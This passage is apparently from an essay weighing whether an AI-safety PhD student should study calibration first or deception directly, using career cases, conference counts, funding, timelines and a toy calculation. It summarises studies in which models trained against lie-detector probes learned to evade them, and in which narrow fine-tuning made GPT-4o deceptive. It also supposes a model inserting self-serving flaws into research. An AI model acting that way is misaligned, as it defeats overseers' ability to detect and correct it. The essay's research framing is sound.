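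Jacob Steinhardt, one of Hendrycks's advisers, was also writing about safety before he graduated. In 2016 he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which explained several core problems to machine-learning researchers, and in 2018 he finished a Stanford thesis on robust learning. He went on to teach at Berkeley and advised two of the fellows in the adjacent column. He may be the best example of how a robustness thesis can help the field through the students its author later supervises.

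Maksym Andriushchenko's path looks more like a change of subject. His 2022 description covers adversarial robustness and reliability, and mentions RobustBench, a standard benchmark he helped develop. He later worked on jailbreaks and was a lead author of *AgentHarm* (2024), a test of whether AI agents will carry out harmful requests. This later work is clearly safety research, and his experience attacking image models must have helped. But the work mostly concerns misuse, so under a strict definition he moved closer to the core problems without quite reaching them.

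Other fellows went into business or worked on making models more capable. Aidan Gomez was studying how to scale networks towards trillions of parameters when Open Philanthropy chose him in 2019. That same year he co-founded Cohere, which sells language models to companies. Noam Brown, a 2018 fellow who had built a poker program that beat top professionals, joined OpenAI and worked on models that reason at length before they answer. So an interest in AI's long-term effects doesn't guarantee a career in safety. But neither of them started with an adjacent topic, so they aren't examples of robustness or fairness research drawing people away from core problems.

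Julius Adebayo is a better example of an adjacent topic leading to a commercial career. In 2019 he was working on fairness, privacy and robustness, and had previously studied bias and interpretability. He later co-founded Guide Labs, a start-up that builds interpretable models. There is no sign that he was hedging or wanted to do anything else, but his career shows that a student with these skills has other options if she never works on core problems.

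The people who got furthest into safety all worked on it during their doctorates, rather than spending five years on a purely adjacent topic first. This pattern could simply reflect which careers are well known. But it fits Gleave's advice to do some safety research throughout the PhD, and it gives Hanna a reason to worry about a plan that leaves all work on deception until after graduation.

### Whether reputation moves too

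The pivot penalty suggests that a reputation earned with good papers on one subject only partly carries over to another, so losing some of it is one of the risks of moving.

Xiang and colleagues have more direct evidence. Among PhD applicants with no recommender in their new field, those who had moved further were less likely to get in. Among those who had one, this penalty was 74% smaller. The difference was statistically significant on both alternative measures of distance but not on the main one, so the result is tentative. It is plausible, though, because a professor in the new field can vouch for an applicant in terms her colleagues understand, and a famous name from the old field may not be able to. All the admission models with full controls also adjusted for how widely cited an applicant's recommenders were, so this isn't just an effect of having more eminent referees.

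Hendrycks's career looks like the best evidence on the other side, but it is hard to say that his robustness papers were the reason people listened to him. In 2023 his organisation published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in machine learning. But Hendrycks was at least as well known for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and for a mathematical function that many language models use, neither of which has much to do with robustness. Hinton had also left Google that month and was already warning about AI in public, so the statement might have attracted the same signatories even if Hendrycks had written his thesis on deception.

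Gleave's reputation probably carried over. FAR.AI was an obvious choice to test Anthropic's safeguards, because he had become known for defeating AI systems in unexpected ways. But testing safeguards closely resembled his earlier work. A robustness specialist can more easily convince people that she can break a safeguard than that she knows whether a model is deceiving its developers.

If Hanna writes a good calibration thesis, a safety team will probably trust her judgment on how far to believe a monitor that reports a 5% chance of deception, but it will have less reason to trust her ideas about what causes deception. Wang advises researchers who change direction to anchor the new work in the conventions of either their old field or their new one, and he wants institutions to pair them with established people in the new field. Hanna could follow both suggestions with a paper on whether deception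 detectors stay well calibrated when a model has learned to lie in a way that was absent from the detector's training data. Her adviser could supervise the statistics, and she would need a co-author who works on deception. That co-author could later write her a recommendation letter.

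## Is the detour still needed, and is there time for it?

Much of the advice to start in an adjacent field dates from years when reviewers seldom saw a paper on deception or oversight. If they now accept such papers about as readily as others, a student gives up less by starting with a core problem. She may also have less time than earlier students. A detour helps mainly after the PhD, so its value depends on how long human research on the core problems will matter.

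### Getting core work accepted

Safety papers are now a regular part of the main conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* counted 101 of them in 2023, 744 in 2025 and 999 in 2026, and the 2026 count doesn't yet include NeurIPS. Reviewers may have become more welcoming, or researchers may just have submitted more safety papers. To find out, we would need to know how many the conferences rejected.

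The available figures allow only a guess at how many safety-related papers ICLR 2026 accepted. In *ICLR 2026 Submission Storm*, a forum user called root (2025) put 1,512 submissions, or 7.7%, in the area for alignment, fairness and safety. ICLR (2026) accepted 5,355 of its 19,525 valid submissions, or 27.4%. At that rate, it would have accepted about 415 papers in this area. A student who sees the process through has better odds than 27.4%, because authors withdrew 5,042 papers and the organisers rejected another 779 for breaking the rules. ICLR accepted 38.9% of the 13,763 papers that got a decision.

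Nobody seems to have published the acceptance rate for safety papers. ICLR keeps rejected submissions online, so someone could run the classifier used for the 2026 count on those too. Competition is stiff on any topic. An ICLR fact sheet (2026) shows the acceptance rate falling from 32% to 27% in a year, and NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports a rate of 24.5%.

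The share of safety papers also depends on the counting method. PIRA's *What ICLR 2026 Is Really About* (2026), a blog post that sorted the conference's posters into overlapping topics, puts safety, alignment and jailbreaks at 17.6%. That is about twice the 8.3% that the stricter count found across ICLR and ICML in 2026. By either measure, a paper on deception is no longer so unusual that organisers must struggle to find reviewers for it. But most of these papers are about interpretability, training methods and attacks, so they are weaker evidence about how reviewers treat the core problems.

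### A prize for a lie detector

The 2026 prizes are more informative about the core problems, though there were very few prizes. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* (Agarwal, Dudik et al., 2026) lists five honourable mentions, which a committee chose from a shortlist of 22 papers. One went to a paper Gleave co-wrote about what happens when developers train a language model against a lie detector.

The detectors were linear probes on the model's internal activity, much like the classifier Hanna wants to build. The researchers trained models on coding tasks where cheating could earn a high score, and penalised them when the detector reported a lie. Some models kept deceiving openly. Others escaped detection, either because their internal activity changed or because they learned to produce deceptive answers that the detector didn't flag. Combining a strong penalty with a limit on how far training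 could move the model from its original behaviour could reduce these failures. The researchers also proved that a common family of training methods puts no direct pressure on a model to manipulate its internal activity.

This is close to the test that a sceptical reviewer would demand of Hanna's thesis. It also bears on Yudkowsky's warning that training against a detector partly selects for thoughts that are harder to detect. The warning was right in some of these experiments, but the amount of evasion depended on choices a developer can make. Reviewers evidently value such work, and Hanna would now have a published result to compare hers with. But she would also have competitors, including the head of an organisation with far more staff than she has.

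ICLR gave no prize to anything similar. *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* (Kamath, Artzi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a committee narrowed 36 candidates to three. The winners were about how compactly a common type of network can represent concepts, why language models do worse in long conversations, and a mathematical method for training networks faster. This is little reason for pessimism, because perhaps only one accepted paper in 130 is squarely about oversight, deception or control. These topics make up roughly 9% of safety papers in the 2026 count, and safety papers were 8.3% of that year's total. If the ten papers that ICLR and ICML honoured (leaving aside prizes for position papers) had been drawn at random, the chance of getting even one on these topics would have been about 7%.

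Alignment is also established enough that criticism of it can win prizes. Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann won ICML's award for the best position paper for a paper arguing that authorities could use the alignment community's methods for censorship.

### Emergent misalignment in *Nature*

Work on unintended generalisation, in which a model learns something broader than its developers meant to teach it, has also appeared in a leading journal. In *Emergent Misalignment* (ICML 2025), Betley et al. trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. On tasks unrelated to code, the model then recommended that AI enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. This didn't happen when the training examples gave an innocent reason for the insecure code, such as a lesson on computer security.

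*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) gave a fuller analysis in *Nature* that January. According to a Nature Asia press release, the effect appears in several models, including one from Alibaba, and nobody yet understands how it spreads from one task to another.

The experiment is encouraging for a student because it required so little. The researchers trained existing models a little further on a narrow task, which many university groups could afford to do. They had no benchmark to beat. They found a surprising behaviour, checked that it appeared in more than one model, and changed the training data to see when it went away. Hanna could design a similar study of deception, though she couldn't count on a result as surprising.

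She could also meet people who work on the core problems at events held around her own field's conferences. FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) describes a meeting of over 300 researchers just before NeurIPS, with talks on deception, sabotage and ways to control untrusted models. A few years ago, a student in an ordinary department might have had to move to London or Berkeley to meet that many.

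### Lang's forecast about universities

Leon Lang, then a PhD student in Amsterdam, predicted something like this in 2023 in *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety*. He expected growing public concern about AI to bring more people and money to safety research in universities than to safety organisations or independent researchers. He also expected, with less confidence, that safety research would grow faster in universities than in companies. He reasoned that most researchers already work in universities, and that new funders would support them because it's the normal thing to do. At Amsterdam he had seen one faculty member planning a course that included scalable oversight and four others beginning to read about existential risk.

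The conference counts fit his forecast, since a falling share of safety papers has any link to a known safety organisation or funder. But the list of these organisations and funders includes Mila, a research institute with close ties to Montreal's universities, as well as companies such as Google DeepMind. A paper with no link to anyone on the list could come from a company that isn't on it. So the falling share shows that outsiders have arrived, and probably that many are academics, but it doesn't measure academia's share.

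Conference papers are also a poor way to compare universities with everyone else. Transformer quotes David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, listing the reasons safety researchers outside universities gave him for not publishing at the usual venues. Some said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Others didn't know how to write a machine-learning paper, or were too busy. A count of accepted papers leaves out these people's work, however much they produce.

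Lang noted that growth in academic safety research would raise the value of a PhD by making it easier to have an alignment career in a university, but lower it by making the kind of research that academics do less neglected. Which effect matters more depends on what the newcomers study. Several people who replied to him expected mostly robustness, interpretability and chatbots that refuse to explain bombs. One guessed that academic research would be near-term and often flawed, but that 0.05% of it might be critical for alignment, which is equivalent to half a paper among the 999 safety papers of 2026.

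### Where theory gets published

Some core topics would be much easier to build a thesis on than others. The 2026 count includes many more papers on scalable oversight than on deception or control. It includes only 27 on agent foundations and 5 on model organisms, which are models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. At around four papers per PhD, all the agent-foundations papers since 2019 would fill about seven theses.

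The low counts may have causes other than rejection by reviewers. Control is a young subject, and its researchers can publish on a company's website and see their results used within weeks. Papers that build model organisms may also appear under another heading, such as deception. A student could probably write an acceptable conference paper on control or model organisms, because she would have experiments to report.

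Theory has a more persistent publication problem. One commenter on Lang's post, who described their own opinions as cynical, said that serious AI venues publish papers that either show that something works or use theory to explain a phenomenon people have already seen. Much work on idealised agents does neither, because those agents don't exist yet. The commenter couldn't imagine how a student would publish enough in the usual venues for a dissertation on aligning a fully autonomous system with everyone's interests.

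Mathematical papers do well, and two of the seven that ICML honoured were almost entirely theoretical. One proved how quickly a certain kind of image-generating model can produce samples. The other proved that a very simple model can show grokking, in which a network first memorises its training data and only much later learns the general rule. Both answered questions that other researchers were already asking. The lie-detector paper combined proofs with experiments. A theoretically minded student could therefore look for a result about something observable in current models, such as when training against a monitor leads to evasion. She would have to leave out some of the questions that interest the people who first worked on agent foundations, and Soares would probably say that those are the questions that matter.

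For such a student, an adjacent topic may still be the only practical way to finish a PhD. She might do better outside a computer science department, where referees would be familiar with arguments about ideal agents, but she would lose some of the advantages of a machine-learning degree.

### Paying for it

Hanna's adviser has a grant for calibration, and money for deception may be harder to find. According to Transformer, federal agencies in the United States have a limited appetite for alignment research. Most organisations in the field rely on donors who worry about transformative AI. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the transition to such AI. Some of this went to universities, but the total also covers non-profits and individual researchers. (Coefficient is also Transformer's main funder.)

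Acknowledgements in published papers suggest that the field depends heavily on this one donor. In the 2026 count, Open Philanthropy appears in twelve times as many safety papers as the next most common donor, the Long-Term Future Fund. A student whose stipend came from Coefficient would be exposed to changes in one organisation's priorities for five years, whereas a calibration researcher can apply to agencies with many other interests.

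Some commenters on Lang's post wanted academics to try ordinary funders first, so that donors could save their money for research that nobody else would support. Under that policy, Hanna's adviser might pay for a deception project partly from a general grant on trustworthy AI, which would leave donors more to spend on theory.

Good supervision is still scarcer than money or reviewers' goodwill. Naomi Saphra told Transformer that safety is a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments and that academia has no shortage of students. A student who wants to work on deception may therefore find that conferences would accept her paper but the few professors who could supervise it have no room for her. That is still a sound reason for some people to start with an adjacent topic, though it doesn't apply to someone like Hanna, whose adviser would let her work on deception with a co-author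 from elsewhere.

### Five years and the forecasts

Gleave and colleagues find a PhD unattractive if transformative AI is likely within five years, because they estimate that becoming a research lead takes about that long. A PhD looks much better if transformative AI is ten years away, since the student would have about five years left to contribute. They add that if current approaches to safety are more or less sufficient, the most valuable work may be scaling them up, which doesn't require many new research leads.

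The condition applies to any PhD, but it matters more for a detour. A student who studies deception from the start has done some core work by the time she graduates, even if it is then too late to do more, while one who spends those years on calibration has only prepared to do core work.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI set a target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Someone who starts a PhD this autumn would be in her second year by then. OpenAI also announced that it had reached an earlier goal, an automated "research intern". It can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still direct it and set the priorities. The March 2028 target is an ambition as well as a forecast, and OpenAI benefits if investors believe it.

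*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey, gives a much later date. The median expert expects artificial general intelligence in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with a strong forecasting record, expects it in 2047. Both dates assume that it arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. The survey also uses a demanding definition, which requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical.

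Together, the experts' two medians imply a roughly 40% chance by 2050, since half of the 80% falls before that date. This is approximate, because the median answers to two questions needn't come from the same person. However, the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

OpenAI and the experts are forecasting different events, so both could be right. A system could do useful AI research in 2028 and still be worse than a good lawyer or accountant for years afterwards. For a student choosing a thesis, the earlier event may matter more, because it would change her own profession. The later one is relevant to how long people will go on doing the research at all.

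Hobbhahn told *Transformer* that publishing takes about three months even at the fastest conferences, a wait he compared to three years anywhere else. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center said that someone who expects AGI within two years might think there is no time to stand around writing. A student with those expectations has a good argument against both of Hanna's proposals and against the PhD.

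### What automation does to research skill

If AI systems take over part of the research before a student graduates, some of what she learned may no longer be scarce. Anthropic estimated in a September 2026 post that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate covers AI research in general, not alignment specifically, and relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it is best treated as a rough sign of the trend.

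There is some outside evidence on which skills AI is automating first. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents research questions from unpublished NeurIPS work. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are limited evidence, and newer models may do better, but the pattern matches OpenAI's account of an intern that needs someone else to set its priorities.

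This is a problem for the argument that students should learn on topics with fast feedback. The agents are already good at implementing and running experiments, the skills that come first in Gleave's plan. A calibration benchmark also has a fixed dataset and an error score to lower, so a company can let an agent try hundreds of variations overnight. Hanna might spend three years becoming skilled at the kind of research that is easiest to hand over to agents.

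The ability to judge results may become more valuable for a while. If agents produce a hundred plausible alignment papers a week, someone has to notice that the detector in one of them works only on the model it was trained on. A good robustness group teaches students to look for such failures, so an adjacent thesis could still prepare a student for the work that remains, but only if she spends it finding where other people's methods fail rather than improving a benchmark score.

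Checking automated alignment research is a form of scalable oversight. A model with aims of its own could write a convincing paper with a flaw that served those aims, and a reviewer who only knew how to compare accuracy figures would be easy to fool. A student who had spent her PhD on deception would be better prepared to look for such flaws. She could also have agents build the deceptive models and run the experiments. Her proposal would then take less of her time, and she would lose less by choosing the topic without a ready-made benchmark.

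Nobody knows how long judgement will stay scarce. If it stayed scarce for only a year or two longer than engineering skill, there would be little point in spending five years acquiring it, whatever the research topic.

### An illustrative calculation

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these considerations interact. Suppose a PhD lasts $T=5$ years, and human work on the core problems matters for $H$ years from the day the student starts. Core work reduces the risk by 0.5 units a year during the PhD, because she is still learning, and by 1 unit a year afterwards. Adjacent work reduces it by 0.4 units a year throughout.

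She has a 70% chance of a research post after an adjacent thesis and 40% after a core one. Without a post she contributes nothing more. If she wrote an adjacent thesis and got a post, she moves to core problems with probability $q$, and the pivot costs her 20% of her output, which leaves 0.8 a year. The expected totals are

$$\text{adjacent} = 0.4T + 0.7(H-T)\,\bigl[0.4(1-q)+0.8q\bigr]$$

$$\text{core} = 0.5T + 0.4(H-T)$$

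With $H=15$, the adjacent thesis contributes 2 units during the PhD. The ten years afterwards add $7(0.4+0.4q)$, for a total of $4.8+2.8q$. The core thesis gives $2.5+4=6.5$. The hedge is better only if $q$, the probability that the student moves, is above 0.61.

| Years that the work matters ($H$) | Core thesis | Adjacent thesis | Adjacent thesis wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3.3 | $2.56+0.56q$ | never |
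| 10 | 4.5 | $3.4+1.4q$ | $q$ is above 0.79 |
| 15 | 6.5 | $4.8+2.8q$ | $q$ is above 0.61 |
| 24 | 10.1 | $7.32+5.32q$ | $q$ is above 0.52 |

With seven years, the hedge loses even if the student is certain to move, because she has only two years left to benefit from her better job prospects. It can win only if $H$ is more than about 8.1. The last row corresponds to the experts' median of 2050 for someone who starts in 2026, and she still needs a slightly better than even chance of moving. However long the work matters, $q$ must be above 0.43 for the hedge to win.

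A student who isn't sure which forecast to believe can average the rows. If she gives equal weight to 7 and 15 years, the core thesis is worth 4.9 and the adjacent one $3.68+1.68q$, so she needs a 73% chance of moving for the adjacent one to match it. If everything were over by March 2028, she wouldn't reach the job market with either thesis, and the core one would be worth 0.75 and the adjacent one 0.6.

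### If the job chances are equal

The hedge's advantage in this calculation comes entirely from its higher chance of leading to a research post, 70% against 40% for the core thesis. If core papers are now respected enough to give both students a 70% chance, then with $H=15$ the core thesis is worth 9.5 and the adjacent one at most 7.6. If both chances are 40%, the core thesis is worth 6.5 and the adjacent one at most 5.2. When the chances are equal, the core thesis is worth more for every $H$, because the student who writes it does more for the core problems in each year of her PhD and at least as much in each year after it.

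The chances needn't be equal for the core thesis to be the better choice. With 15 years and a student who is certain to move, it is better if it gives her at least a 51% chance of a post. The prizes and conference counts matter mainly because they bear on that chance. Nobody has measured it, but a student with an ICML paper on deception would probably have better prospects than the original 40% suggests, while one who wrote on agent foundations might well have worse.

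People who recommend adjacent topics as training think that moving makes a researcher better rather than worse. With equal 70% chances and 15 years, a student who is certain to move would have to do core work about 7% better than one who started there. That seems possible if her adjacent supervisor was a much better teacher. With seven years, she would have to be 36% better, which is a lot to expect from a choice of topic.

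A permanent loss of 20% could also be too harsh for a small move within machine learning, because scientists who change direction may suffer only at first. With no loss and the original job chances, the hedge wins at 15 years if $q$ is above 0.40, and at seven years only if $q$ is above 0.88.

The value of the adjacent work also affects the result. If that work is worth 0.1 a year, which might be right for a fairness thesis on the evidence so far, the hedge never wins at 15 years. If it is worth more than 0.54, as a supporter might claim for some interpretability research, the adjacent thesis wins even if the student never moves. She then doesn't need to hedge, because she can already do the most good where she is.

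The calculation assumes that people without a research post contribute nothing, which is too severe, since a graduate could advise a regulator or build monitoring tools as an engineer. Relaxing this assumption would favor the core thesis, because a student who writes one is more likely to end up without a research post. The calculation also leaves out the people who would take a post if she didn't, and it counts only her contribution to reducing the risk. If she values a research career for its own sake, she may reasonably prefer the hedge's 70% chance of one to the core thesis's 40%, even where the calculation favors the core thesis.

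Hanna could also start with calibration and turn to deception after two years. Her core work would then begin with the pivot penalty, so by the end of the PhD she would have contributed 2 units, the same as on the pure hedge. But she would already have moved, so $q$ is 1. With $H=15$ her total is $2+8p$, where $p$ is her chance of a research post, and she beats the core thesis if $p$ is above 0.56. A calibration paper or two and one on deception might raise $p$ that far. With only seven years left, those papers wouldn't be enough, and she should start on deception now.
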